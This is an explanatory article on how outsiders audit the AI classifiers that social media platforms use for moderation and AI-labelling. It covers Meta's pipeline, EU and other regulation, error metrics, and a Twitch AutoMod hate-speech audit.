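# Third-party audits of the AI systems that classify content on social media, and the regulation behind them

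## How platforms use AI to classify posts, and what an outsider can see

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok receive far more posts than people could read, so they leave most of the sorting to software. A content classifier is a machine-learning system that assigns a post to a category, such as hate speech, nudity or AI-generated media. It is one part of the moderation pipeline, which also includes blocklists, matching against known files, user reports and human reviewers. The whole pipeline determines what happens to a post.

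Platforms have often refused to give details of these systems or have made misleading statements about them, according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. Academics, journalists and campaign groups therefore test the systems themselves. A third-party audit is a test by people whom the platform neither employs nor pays. It is usually a black-box audit, in which the auditors see what goes in and what visibly comes out, but not the model, its scores or its training data.

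### One post through the pipeline

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, provides the fullest public description of a single pipeline. Its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers the EU from January to June 2025. The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, and its strictest duties apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users there.

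Suppose someone in France posts a photo with a caption on Facebook. Meta first checks the account against rate limits, which slow down bots by capping how fast an account can post or do other things. Matching software then compares the photo and the text with material that Meta has already found to break its rules. If the match is exact or nearly exact, Meta typically removes the post.

Near-matching is difficult, as Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) illustrates with three images. The first carries a misleading headline about public health. The second is a screenshot of the first, with a computer's menu bar across the top. The third looks almost identical, but two small changes of wording make the headline accurate. Good software would match the screenshot to the original but not the corrected version. If the matching is too loose, Meta removes millions of acceptable posts,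 and if it is too strict, the screenshot stays up. An auditor who posts a well-known violating image may therefore be testing only the list of known files, and has to post something new to learn about the classifier.

If nothing matches, classifiers estimate how likely it is that the post violates a given policy. Meta says a separate enforcement system then determines whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a human reviewer. Platforms usually act when the estimate exceeds a set threshold. A platform can set one threshold for removal and a lower one for human review, and it can change either without retraining the model. So if the same test gives different results in March and June, the classifier itself may not have changed.

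Human reviewers receive the posts that the software passes on, along with some of those that users report. Meta orders their queue by how severe the harm could be, how fast people are sharing the post and how likely it is to violate the rules. An auditor's test post will tend to sit low in that queue because hardly anyone shares it. Meta's software settles some user reports without human review, although people handle formal notices of illegal content under the DSA. Bullying is a typical case for a reviewer, according to Meta's *How review teams work*, because the same remark can be abuse or a joke depending on how two people know each other.

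A user whose post Meta removes can appeal, and may then be able to go to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions. In the first half of 2025, Meta received about 2.25 million appeals against removals of posts (excluding advertisements and Marketplace listings) and restored about 786,000 posts. The restoration rate varied widely by policy, at 55% of appeals for nudity and 12% for hateful conduct.

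Reviewers' decisions then become training data, so the classifier learns from earlier human judgements, including the mistaken ones. Before Meta fully launches a new classifier, it runs the system on current posts without letting it act, logs what it would have done and has people check the results. Meta reviews each advertisement when the advertiser places the order, relying mainly on automated tools.

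### Recognising AI-generated media

Platforms also classify images, videos and audio by whether AI generated or altered them, so that they can tell users with a notice called an AI label. They use two quite different methods to find out.

One way to detect AI-generated media is to read a provenance signal, which is machine-readable evidence of a file's origin. The signal may be ordinary metadata, a C2PA Content Credential (a signed record of the tool that made the file and the edits that followed), or an invisible watermark (a faint pattern that the image generator adds and matching software can detect). A valid signal is strong evidence of a file's origin, but a missing one is only weak evidence that the file wasn't AI-generated, because screenshots discard metadata, some editing damages watermarks, and many generators add no signal.

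Platforms can also use a trained detector to guess from the content whether media is synthetic. The detector is a content classifier like those for nudity or hate speech, except that its training examples are real and synthetic media. It produces a score, and the platform needs to set a threshold for applying an AI label. The platform may still miss a synthetic video or label a genuine photograph as AI. A detector can work on a file that has lost its metadata, but it may do badly on the output of a generator that was absent from its training data.

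Users can also declare AI material when they post it. An outsider often cannot tell from a label which of these routes produced it. An auditor can partly test this by uploading the same image twice, once with its metadata and once without. If only the copy with metadata gets a label, the platform was probably reading the metadata.

### How far automation has gone by 2026

*Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), an essay for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, calls automated moderation the "new norm". Platforms began with spam filters, lists of banned words, and matching against known files of child abuse and terrorist material. In 2017, Facebook described using AI against violent extremist content. Platforms automated more during the 2020 pandemic, when the human moderation workforce suddenly shrank and social media use rose. EFF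 argued at the time that the extra automation should be temporary, but it remained in place.

The share of removals that are automated depends heavily on which types of content are counted. Meta removed 23.8 million ordinary Facebook posts in the EU in the first half of 2025, and 81% of those removals (19.3 million) were automated. Spam made up nearly half of the total, and software handles almost all spam. Without spam, the automated share falls to 66%. The share was 94% for nudity, 49% for hateful conduct, 15% for bullying and 11% for violence and incitement. People still made most of the removal decisions in the last three categories, where context matters most.

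TikTok's figures are higher. IT-Online reported that the company removed 184.0 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 178.0 million of them (97%) by automated means, and later reinstated 8.8 million. All these percentages cover only removals, not the far more numerous cases in which software checked a post and left it up, rightly or wrongly.

On 19 March Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on the outside companies that help it enforce its rules. The new tools build on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta says they work in the languages of 98% of people online, while its earlier systems covered around 80 languages. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement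 with AI* (2026), a new system replaces existing methods only after it has consistently outperformed them in tests, which include a comparison with Meta's most experienced reviewers. People still make the final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts and on reports to law enforcement.

The change seems to have moved quickly. By the middle of the year, language models had replaced half of all requests for human review, and Meta was aiming for them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. These figures come from heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Financial Times. Meta reportedly began with Google's Gemini and then told staff to move to its own model, Muse Spark. Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) reports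 that some employees say the new systems often take down acceptable posts; Meta rejects the criticism. Meta's written rules stay the same, so an audit from 2024 may describe how a system that Meta has since replaced applied rules that are still in force.

### What a user sees and what stays hidden

A platform can block a post before it appears, remove it later, label it, restrict it to adults or leave it up. Users can see these outcomes, but they cannot see the classifier's score or the threshold for acting on it. They usually cannot see whether the platform has reduced the post's reach, and they often cannot tell whether a person or a program made the decision.

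Almost no one except the person who posted can tell when a platform demotes a post, which reduces its reach without removing it. In the EU in the first half of 2025, Meta removed about 26,000 Facebook posts as violent or graphic and demoted about 285,000, nearly eleven for every removal. An outsider who checked only whether posts were still online would have missed all the demotions. Users in the EU can ask for a review when their post is demoted, so they sometimes know about it.

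"Left up" is the hardest result to interpret. The classifier may have given the post a low score, or a high one just short of the threshold. The post may also be waiting in a queue, or a reviewer may have approved it. The auditor sees the same result in each case. When a post is removed, the timing helps a little. Removal within seconds suggests software, but removal after two days could be the work of software or a human reviewer.

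### Counting errors

Auditors need a ground truth, the classification they treat as correct, to identify mistakes. They usually get it from human annotators or from knowing how a file was made. They can then sort the results into four groups. The counts below are invented.

| | Platform removed it | Platform left it up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post breaks the rules | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Post is acceptable | 30 | 9,770 | 9,800 |
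| Total | 150 | 9,850 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system removes, here 120 of 200, or 60%. Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rules, here 120 of 150, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that the system removes, here 30 of 9,800, or about 0.3%. The same arithmetic applies to AI labels, with "AI-generated" in place of "rule-breaking" and "labelled" in place of "removed". Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall, because the platform then acts only on the clearest cases.

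Precision also depends on how common violations are. Suppose an auditor submits 100 violating and 100 acceptable posts to the system in the table, and its recall and false positive rate stay the same. The system would remove 60 of the violating posts and, on average, less than one acceptable post. Its precision would be above 99%, but only because the auditor chose an even mix. Recall and the false positive rate are therefore the safer figures to take from such a test.

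The denominator matters just as much in the platforms' own statistics. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports, under "enforcement precision", that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That is a share of all content, whereas precision usually means the share of removals that were correct. Calculated Meta's way, the error rate in the table is only 0.3% (30 out of 10,000), even though one removal in five was a mistake.

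A more useful number is the overturn rate, the share of automated actions that Meta later reversed. Meta reported a rate of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together in the first half of 2025. For ordinary Facebook posts, the rate across 24 languages ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7%. All 24 rates are above the combined figure, which presumably includes many other kinds of action. Meta calls the measure only approximate, because the company sometimes reverses actions that were not errors and leaves some errors in place. Neither statistic measures recall, because both leave out violating posts that the software missed.

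### Who audits, and how

Commercial audit firms and regulators also examine platforms. Article 37 of the DSA obliges the largest platforms to pay an external firm to audit them, and Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* lists the results with Meta's replies. These audits are independent in law, and the firms get access to internal material, but each platform chooses the firm it pays. Regulators make their own inquiries, with legal powers that no campaign group has. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) argues that regulators should use those powers to interview staff and to examine a company's policies and internal processes as well as the outcomes. It also describes code audits, in which the auditor reads the software itself. The software's effects can still be hard to see, because codebases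 are huge and few engineers at a large company understand the whole.

Without such access, outsiders mostly use three designs. In a controlled upload, auditors post material whose correct classification they already know and record what the platform does with it. This gives the clearest evidence of misses and false alarms, but only for the material the auditors chose to post.

Auditors can also open a test account with a chosen profile, such as a 13-year-old's, and record what the platform shows it or allows it to do. When a program runs the account, researchers call it a sock puppet. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that such an account is at best a proxy for a real user.

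The remaining design is to sample public posts, either by scraping (using a program to copy what web pages display) or through an interface that the platform provides for researchers. Annotators then judge which posts break the rules. The posts are real, but the sample includes only those that survived moderation, so auditors can find violations that the platform missed but not posts that it removed, rightly or wrongly. They can study removed posts only if they saved copies early and checked later which had disappeared.

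Unlike all of these, an audit of a recommendation feed examines which posts a platform selects and ranks for a particular user. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, addresses this kind of system in its announcement *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*.

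## The laws that give outsiders a reason to test

Several laws now hold platforms responsible for how well their moderation works overall, which gives outsiders a reason to measure it. Regulators may want the results. The EU has the most detailed rules, in the DSA and in its AI Act of 2024. A classifier's individual mistakes do not usually break any law. If Instagram's software mistakes a holiday photo for nudity and deletes it, the error may matter only to the person who posted it.

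### The Digital Services Act

The DSA largely lets platforms write their own rules about lawful content, but it requires them to enforce those rules properly. Under Article 14, a platform's terms must describe its moderation tools, including any algorithmic decision-making. The platform must also apply its restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with regard for freedom of expression and other fundamental rights. A platform may fail to be diligent if it rarely removes the hate speech it bans, or fail to be proportionate if it deletes thousands of news reports about terrorism. A single mistake doesn't prove either failure, so an auditor needs enough cases to show a pattern.

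As a result, a platform with fewer rules has less to enforce. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of four platforms by Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, found that X lets users label their AI content but does not explicitly require it. It also found that Instagram's labelling rule covers realistic video and audio but not images, so an unlabelled AI image there does not break that rule.

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms, except those run by small companies, to report on their moderation at least once a year. Platforms that use automation must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Under Article 42, the largest platforms must report every six months and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language, which is why Meta publishes separate overturn rates for Slovenian and Maltese. Article 15 doesn't set a formula for these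 figures or a minimum score. Meta's overturn rate leaves out missed violations, which outside tests can help to count.

Under Article 17, platforms must also give users a statement of reasons when they remove or demote a post, and disclose any use of automation in finding the post or deciding what to do with it. They send these statements to a public database. Outsiders cannot use it to find posts that the classifiers missed either, since a post left untouched produces no statement. The database is also not much help with AI labels. Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to filter it for labelling decisions by the four platforms they studied.

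Articles 34 and 35 apply only to the largest platforms and search engines. At least once a year, these companies must assess the systemic risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health and children. They must consider how their moderation systems affect those risks and account for regional and linguistic differences. A hate-speech classifier that works in German but fails in Maltese could therefore be evidence of a poorly managed risk. They must also assess the risks before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them. Meta's replacement of older systems with language models might qualify, but Article 34 does not define the phrase.

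The platform must then reduce the risks with measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". Article 35 lists eleven possible measures, including changes to content moderation and tests of algorithmic systems. The last, Article 35(1)(k), is to put "prominent markings" on generated or manipulated images, audio and video that resemble existing people, places or events and falsely appear authentic. It also includes giving users an easy way to indicate such content.

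These are measures a platform may take, so a missing label does not in itself breach the DSA. Rijsbosch and colleagues point to two documents that strengthen the expectation of labelling. In its 2024 guidelines on elections, the European Commission recommends clear labels that stay in place when users re-share a post. The 2025 Code of Conduct on Disinformation commits its signatories, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, to policies against manipulative uses of generative AI that include proactive detection and warnings to users.

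The Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the DSA intentionally or through negligence. It can fine a platform up to 1% for giving incorrect or misleading answers to its requests for information. Before deciding that a platform has broken the law, the Commission must send it preliminary findings, a formal statement of the suspected breach. The platform can offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding instead of pursuing the case. The DSA separately provides for commercial audits (Article 37) and researchers' access to data (Article 40).

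### Who must mark or label AI-generated media

The DSA covers content that is already on a platform. Article 50 of the AI Act applies earlier, to the companies that offer AI generators and the people who use them professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, set out who has to do what. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

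A provider is a company or other body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. If the system generates content, the provider must mark the output in a machine-readable way and give people who may see the content a way to detect the mark. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The provider's invisible watermark does not count as the deployer's label, because viewers would need a tool to find it.

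Under the AI Act, a platform that only carries other people's posts is neither a provider nor a deployer. The Act does not oblige such a platform to preserve marks and labels, though the European Commission strongly encourages it. A platform becomes a provider when it offers its own image generator, and a deployer when it uses AI to make its advertising.

The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The Commission's examples include people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and share them on social media. Anyone who regularly earns money from the activity counts as a professional. Suppose a student makes a realistic video of a flood in Paris for fun and posts it on TikTok. The company behind the generator has to mark the file, but the AI Act doesn't require the student to label the video. If the file loses its mark, TikTok's legal reasons to find and label the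 video come from the DSA. Partly for this reason, Rijsbosch and colleagues expect labelling by platforms to remain essential.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law called the AI Omnibus gave providers whose generators were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking output. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported the law's formal adoption in July. The extra time covered only the marking and detection duties, so professional users had to label new deepfakes from 2 August. Nobody has to label deepfakes made before that date, so an auditor testing compliance needs to know when each file was made.

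Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small and medium-sized companies. National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 50, together with the Commission's AI Office for some systems. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, including an auditor, can complain to them.

### What counts as a deepfake

The AI Act defines a deepfake as an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI that resembles an existing person, thing, place or event and that a person could wrongly take to be authentic or truthful. In its July guidelines, the European Commission divides this definition into four criteria, and content must meet all of them.

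The content must show a person, object, place, entity (such as an animal) or event. The subject must also be "existing", which the Commission interprets broadly to include anything that could plausibly exist. This can cover an invented woman on an invented street, but not a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. The resemblance must be close but need not be exact.

Finally, the content must falsely appear authentic or truthful to a person. This depends on how the likely audience would understand it, including children, older people and others who may be easier to mislead. The creator does not need to intend any deception. A photorealistic image is more likely to be a deepfake, but context also matters, since cinema audiences, for example, expect special effects. Small edits, such as correcting the colour or removing a passer-by, do not usually create a deepfake, but substantial changes to the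 background of a news photograph may.

Article 35(1)(k) of the DSA has very similar wording but covers fakes made with any tool, so a convincing clip from a video game could fall under it even though no AI system produced the clip. Rijsbosch and colleagues found no DSA guidance equivalent to the Commission's guidelines for the AI Act, so they used the criteria from those guidelines in their audit. Labelling illegal content does not make it legal under either law.

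### Laws outside the EU

Other governments have chosen quite different duties. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, lists the EU, California, India, South Korea and Vietnam as places with new or forthcoming rules on AI labels. The table compares the EU's laws with five others.

| Law | Main duty on platforms | Start date | Enforcer | Accuracy level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Enforce their own rules, report accuracy and, if very large, reduce systemic risks | August 2023 for the first very large platforms; February 2024 for others | European Commission and national regulators | None |
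| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Mark the output of their own generators; no duty for simply hosting posts | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by existing generators | National authorities and the AI Office | None |
| UK Online Safety Act | Assess and reduce the risk of illegal content; protect children | 17 March 2025 for illegal content; 25 July 2025 for children | Ofcom | Only for certain technology that Ofcom orders a platform to use |
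| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request | 19 May 2026 | Federal Trade Commission | None |
| California AI Transparency Act | Detect, display and preserve provenance data | 1 January 2027 for large platforms | State attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel | None |
| China's labelling measures | Label content on the basis of metadata, user declarations or detected traces | 1 September 2025 | Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies | None |
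| India's amended IT rules | Ask users to declare synthetic content, check their answers and label it | 20 February 2026 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | None |

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 is the closest law to the DSA. Platforms must use proportionate systems to limit illegal content and remove it quickly once they know about it, but they have no general duty to label AI-generated media. The Act provides for accuracy standards only when Ofcom, the communications regulator, orders a platform to use accredited technology against terrorist or child abuse material. That technology must meet minimum standards of accuracy that the government approves. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

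The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including images made with AI. It requires platforms to respond to removal requests, so a company could comply without running a classifier. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies, which matching software can find. An auditor would naturally measure how quickly a platform responds. The Act protects platforms from liability when they remove material in good faith, so they have little reason to worry about false positives.

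California's provenance requirements will be easier to test than most. AB 853, a 2025 amendment to the state's AI Transparency Act, will require platforms with more than 2 million monthly users to check files for provenance data in a widely adopted format, tell users about it and avoid knowingly removing it. Platforms will not have to determine from the pixels whether an image is synthetic. An auditor could upload a file with a valid C2PA Content Credential, see whether the platform displays the information, then download the file and check whether the credential is still there. Each violation can cost a platform $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation.

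China's rules require more of platforms, because even a file without provenance data may need a label. A platform must label a file as AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-generated if the only evidence is the user's declaration, and as suspected AI if there is no declaration but the platform detects traces of AI. The label's wording therefore gives an outsider a clue about how the platform classified the file, which labels elsewhere often do not provide.

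India relies more on users. Social media companies with more than 5 million registered users must ask them whether their posts are synthetic and use reasonable technical measures to check the answers. A platform that knowingly ignores the rules risks losing its protection from liability for what users post. An auditor could test a platform's checks by posting a synthetic video and declaring it real, although this might break the platform's terms.

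### Whether regulation prompts audits

Among audits of AI labels, there is mixed evidence that outsiders test platforms because of these laws.

Rijsbosch and colleagues designed their audit around a legal duty. Their first research question was what EU law expects platforms to label. They searched for posts with words such as "flood" and "war" to find material related to the DSA's systemic risks, and their annotators applied the Commission's new deepfake criteria. They say the law's open-ended expectations and the lack of independent evidence were a central motivation for the work.

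Indicator tested whether five platforms had kept their promises to label synthetic content. Its audit mentions regulation, but only as background. Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, then posted them on all five platforms. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, told Indicator that the results showed such voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously".

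Other researchers were responding to misuse. In early 2024, DiResta and Goldstein studied how spammers and scammers used AI-generated images to build audiences on Facebook. They found no platform labels on the 120 pages they examined. Rijsbosch and colleagues say this was probably because Meta had not yet introduced them. The research group AI Forensics has checked labels around elections. It is harder to tell whether the law prompted those audits, since elections attract attention anyway and harm to them is also one of the DSA's systemic risks.

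Regulation is therefore one motive among several. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that earlier studies did not explicitly base their methods on EU law. Many of those studies would probably have happened without it. Regulation more clearly affects what auditors measure. An audit of companies' promises can count every synthetic image equally, while an audit based on the DSA has a reason to concentrate on realistic fakes about wars and elections.

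A platform's promises and its legal duties also overlap. Once a platform writes a labelling rule into its terms, Article 14 obliges it to enforce that rule in the EU. A company may also make a promise because it expects a law. An auditor's stated reason for a test is therefore not enough to determine whether regulation played a part.

Legislators could instead require independent audits, as Article 37 of the DSA does. In the US, *How to Hold Social Media Platforms Accountable* (Costello, Almassian and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model state law that would require independent audits and make the results public. These audits would cover recommendation algorithms, so they might not show how well a platform's content classifiers work.

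### Why outsiders have to choose the benchmark

Article 50 requires marking and detection methods to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an effective method can detect the provider's marks and help people recognise AI-generated content. A reliable method accurately distinguishes such content from other material in normal conditions, and a robust one still does so after common alterations or deliberate attacks. Interoperable methods work with those of other companies. The guidelines set no minimum recall or maximum false positive rate. Providers must meet the requirements as far as is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art.

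A code of practice from June 2026 makes the duties more concrete. According to Faegre Drinker, it generally requires providers to use several layers of machine-readable marking. Companies that sign the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, and those that do not should compare their own measures with it. But the code is for providers and deployers of AI systems, and it does not set how many fakes a platform has to catch under the DSA, which also gives no numeric threshold for "effective".

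In a hypothetical audit, an auditor uploads 100 AI-generated images, of which 80 carry a provenance signal and 50 meet the Commission's definition of a deepfake. The platform labels 60 images, all of them with signals, and 20 of those 60 are deepfakes. It has therefore labelled 60% of the AI images, 75% of the images with signals and 40% of the deepfakes. All three figures are correct, and the auditor has to decide which one best measures compliance with the duty. None of them measures how often the platform labels genuine photographs as AI.

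Legislators have good reasons to avoid a fixed number. Detection methods change quickly, and a target for recall alone could do harm, because a platform might reach it by lowering its threshold and putting AI labels on real photographs. A fair target would need to cover both missed AI content and false labels, and specify the test material. Without a target, however, a platform and a critic can disagree about whether the same system is effective, and neither is plainly wrong.

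Rijsbosch and colleagues had to make many such choices. They judged each post as a viewer with low digital literacy might see it when watching once at normal speed. They judged resemblance mainly by whether the post looked like a genuine recording, because they could not compare every scene with a real original. They did not count a mention of AI in the caption as a label, whereas AI Forensics had counted AI hashtags in an earlier audit, and that decision alone could make a platform look better or worse.

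The criteria were difficult to apply even with a shared codebook. Three annotators independently judged the same 50 posts, and their agreement on the main questions ranged from 0.51 to 0.91 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They resolved their differences through discussion. Rijsbosch and colleagues do not claim to assess legal compliance, because the DSA's expectations are still open to interpretation and outsiders cannot see all of a platform's internal practices or its exchanges with regulators.

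## Sending test messages to a moderation filter

Text is the easiest content to test in bulk, because auditors can borrow thousands of labelled messages. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, did this on Twitch, a live-video platform where viewers talk to each other and to the streamer in a text chat. They sent more than 107,000 messages through AutoMod, the tool that Twitch gives streamers to filter their chat. At its strictest setting, AutoMod blocked only 22% of the hateful messages.

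AutoMod uses machine learning to pick out unwanted messages. It "blocks" a message by holding it in a queue, where the streamer or a moderator can approve or reject it. Streamers choose which categories to filter and how strictly, on a scale from 0 (no filtering) to 4 (maximum filtering). The audit measured whether AutoMod blocked a message, not what a moderator would have done next.

### Choosing a platform

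Shukla and colleagues needed a platform where they could post hate speech without exposing the public to it. They also wanted it to have its own configurable machine-learning filters, because testing a list of banned words would show only how complete the list was. They surveyed the 43 largest platforms that host users' posts and found two candidates, Twitch and Reddit, then considered Discord separately. All three offer private spaces, but only Twitch had its own machine-learning filter for offensive text. Twitch also gave a reason for each message it held.

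Most large platforms failed at least one of these requirements, so auditors cannot easily use the same design on them. The results are also specific to Twitch, because other companies train their own classifiers and set different thresholds.

### Three bots in a private stream

The auditors opened streams that only the research team could see. In each test they ran three bots, which are programs that use Twitch through registered accounts. The sender posted the test messages, and the receiver recorded every message that a viewer would see in the chat. The log bot subscribed to Twitch's feed of moderation events, which listed each message that AutoMod held, the words that triggered the decision and an internal category such as ableism, misogyny, racism or homophobia.

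Suppose the sender posts an insult about disabled people. If the receiver records it, AutoMod has let it through. If it appears in the log under "ableism", AutoMod has held it for the expected reason. Without the log, the auditors would have known only that the message was missing, not which filter was responsible.

Twitch limits how fast an account can post, so the sender stayed below 20 messages every 30 seconds. At that pace, a single sender needs almost two days to post 107,000 messages. The auditors sent about 300,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2025, while Twitch repeatedly banned their accounts. The total exceeds 107,000 presumably because they sent many messages several times with different filters on.

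### The test messages

The messages came from four English-language datasets that other researchers had built to train or test hate-speech classifiers.

The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains real social media posts. Shukla and colleagues took 20,000 of them and, for their main results, counted a post as hateful only if every annotator had found it offensive. DynaHate has about 41,000 messages, which trained annotators produced over four rounds to fool classifiers. Just over half of the messages are hateful.

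The other two datasets focus on implicit hate, which attacks a group through stereotypes, insinuation or coded language instead of slurs. The Implicit Hate Corpus supplied about 6,000 such posts from Twitter, and the auditors added 6,000 harmless ones. ToxiGen consists of statements about minority groups that the language model GPT-3 generated. The auditors sampled 20,000 hateful and 20,000 harmless statements, classifying each by the type of prompt that produced it and the score another model gave it. These labels therefore came largely from software, so some of AutoMod's apparent mistakes may be labeling errors.

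None of these messages came from Twitch chat, which is often short, fast and full of in-jokes. The audit can show how AutoMod handles particular kinds of hate speech, but not what share of the hate on Twitch gets through.

### A filter as a function

Shukla and colleagues describe each filter as a function from text to 0 or 1:

F: T → {0, 1}

T is the set of all messages someone could send. For a message t in T, F(t) is 1 if the filter treats t as a violation and 0 if it lets t through. AutoMod has four such functions for discrimination, covering disability; misogyny; race, ethnicity and religion; and sex, sexuality and gender. When a streamer switches on several filters, the combined function is 1 if any of them returns 1. Switching on another filter can therefore block more messages but never fewer.

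The definition separates what a filter does from what it is supposed to do. Each filter has a matching criterion, such as misogyny, which people have to interpret. The auditors get F(t) from the bots and the correct answer from the dataset, so they can calculate recall and the other measures.

Sending test messages also assumes that the decision depends only on the message's own text. The auditors checked this by sending 100 hateful messages, of which Twitch blocked 35. When they sent the same 100 again with harmless messages in between, Twitch blocked the same 35. Changing the order made no difference either. AutoMod seemed to judge each message in isolation, but a shuffled list is not much like a conversation, and a realistic dialogue might have been a harder test.

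### What got through

The table shows the results with all four discrimination filters set to maximum. The true negative rate is the share of acceptable messages that got through, which equals 100% minus the false positive rate.

| Dataset | Recall | Precision | True negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 19% | 42% | 91% | 73% |
| DynaHate | 41% | 54% | 59% | 49% |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 86% | 98% | 53% |
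| Implicit Hate Corpus | 6% | 70% | 97% | 52% |
| Overall | 22% | 56% | 84% | 55% |

The overall recall of 22% depends heavily on the mix of datasets. The auditors would have reported 41% with DynaHate alone and less than 7% with only the two implicit-hate datasets. Precision also depends on the mix, and would be lower in an ordinary chat, where hate is rarer.

AutoMod had its highest recall on DynaHate, but it also blocked 41% of the acceptable messages in that dataset (a true negative rate of 59%). It was just as likely to block a harmless DynaHate message as a hateful one, so its decisions there were no better than chance. On the implicit-hate datasets, AutoMod blocked few acceptable messages, mainly because it blocked very few messages of any kind.

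Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, is a poor guide here. About three quarters of the SBIC posts counted as acceptable, so a filter that blocked nothing would have scored around 75%, slightly better than AutoMod's 73%. The SBIC precision of 42% may be too low, because a post counted as hateful only if the annotators were unanimous, and the "acceptable" group therefore included posts that most of them had found offensive. When Shukla and colleagues relaxed that rule to count more of the disputed posts as hateful, recall fell further.

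Stricter settings did not solve the problem for streamers. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, recall rose only from 5.3% at the lowest active level to 6.4% at the highest.

Other models could identify most of the hateful messages. Shukla and colleagues gave seven freely available language models Twitch's written guidelines and asked them to judge a balanced sample of 10,000 messages. The models caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful ones, compared with 24% for AutoMod on the same sample. Some also produced many more false positives, but the published scores imply that two of the seven wrongly flagged only about a fifth of the acceptable messages, not far above AutoMod's rate. The comparison did not cover cost or speed, though a live chat filter has to answer almost instantly.

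### Messages that vanished before AutoMod

Some messages appeared neither in the chat nor in the moderation log. The auditors sent a few of them again by hand, and Twitch refused to post them. Most contained specific slurs. Shukla and colleagues suspect that a site-wide filter stops such messages before they reach AutoMod, which works within a single channel. They call these messages "pre-filtered".

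The recall figures depend on whether a vanished message counts as a success for AutoMod. Shukla and colleagues do not state their rule, but the appendix suggests that they count vanished messages as caught. With AutoMod switched off, recall on the Implicit Hate Corpus was 0.18% instead of zero, which they attribute to pre-filtering. In another test, they attribute 37.4% of the recall on hate against Black people to pre-filtering.

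The 22% is therefore best read as the combined result of AutoMod and the filter in front of it, so AutoMod's own recall must be lower. Viewers would not notice the difference, since they don't see the message in either case. But anyone trying to improve the system would want to know how many of the blocked messages were caught by a list of banned words. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, the list caught almost none, because those messages rarely contain slurs.

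### Differences between filters and target groups

The auditors also tested each filter alone on the kind of hate it is meant to catch. They left out the Implicit Hate Corpus, which had too few examples of each kind.

| Recall of each filter | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 22.4% | 44.2% | 2.9% | 10.6% |
| Misogyny | 27.3% | 25.8% | 3.9% | 19.0% |
| Race, ethnicity and religion | 17.3% | 20.5% | 6.6% | 12.3% |
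| Sex, sexuality and gender | 32.0% | 25.3% | 5.7% | 17.5% |

The columns for single datasets give a fairer comparison of the filters than the last column, where the ranking partly reflects which dataset supplied the messages. The misogyny filter comes first in the last column and the disability filter comes last, even though the disability filter had by far the highest recall on DynaHate. It ranks last overall because about 2,800 of its roughly 3,600 test messages were from ToxiGen, where every filter did badly.

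Pre-filtering complicates the comparison further. Shukla and colleagues report pre-filtering rates of 54.8% for the material on sex, sexuality and gender and 1.5% for misogyny. They describe these as percentages of all test messages, but if vanished messages count as caught, the first rate can't exceed the filter's recall, which was 17.5%. The figures would make sense as percentages of the caught messages. Either way, Twitch seems to rely on banned words much more for homophobic and transphobic abuse than for misogyny.

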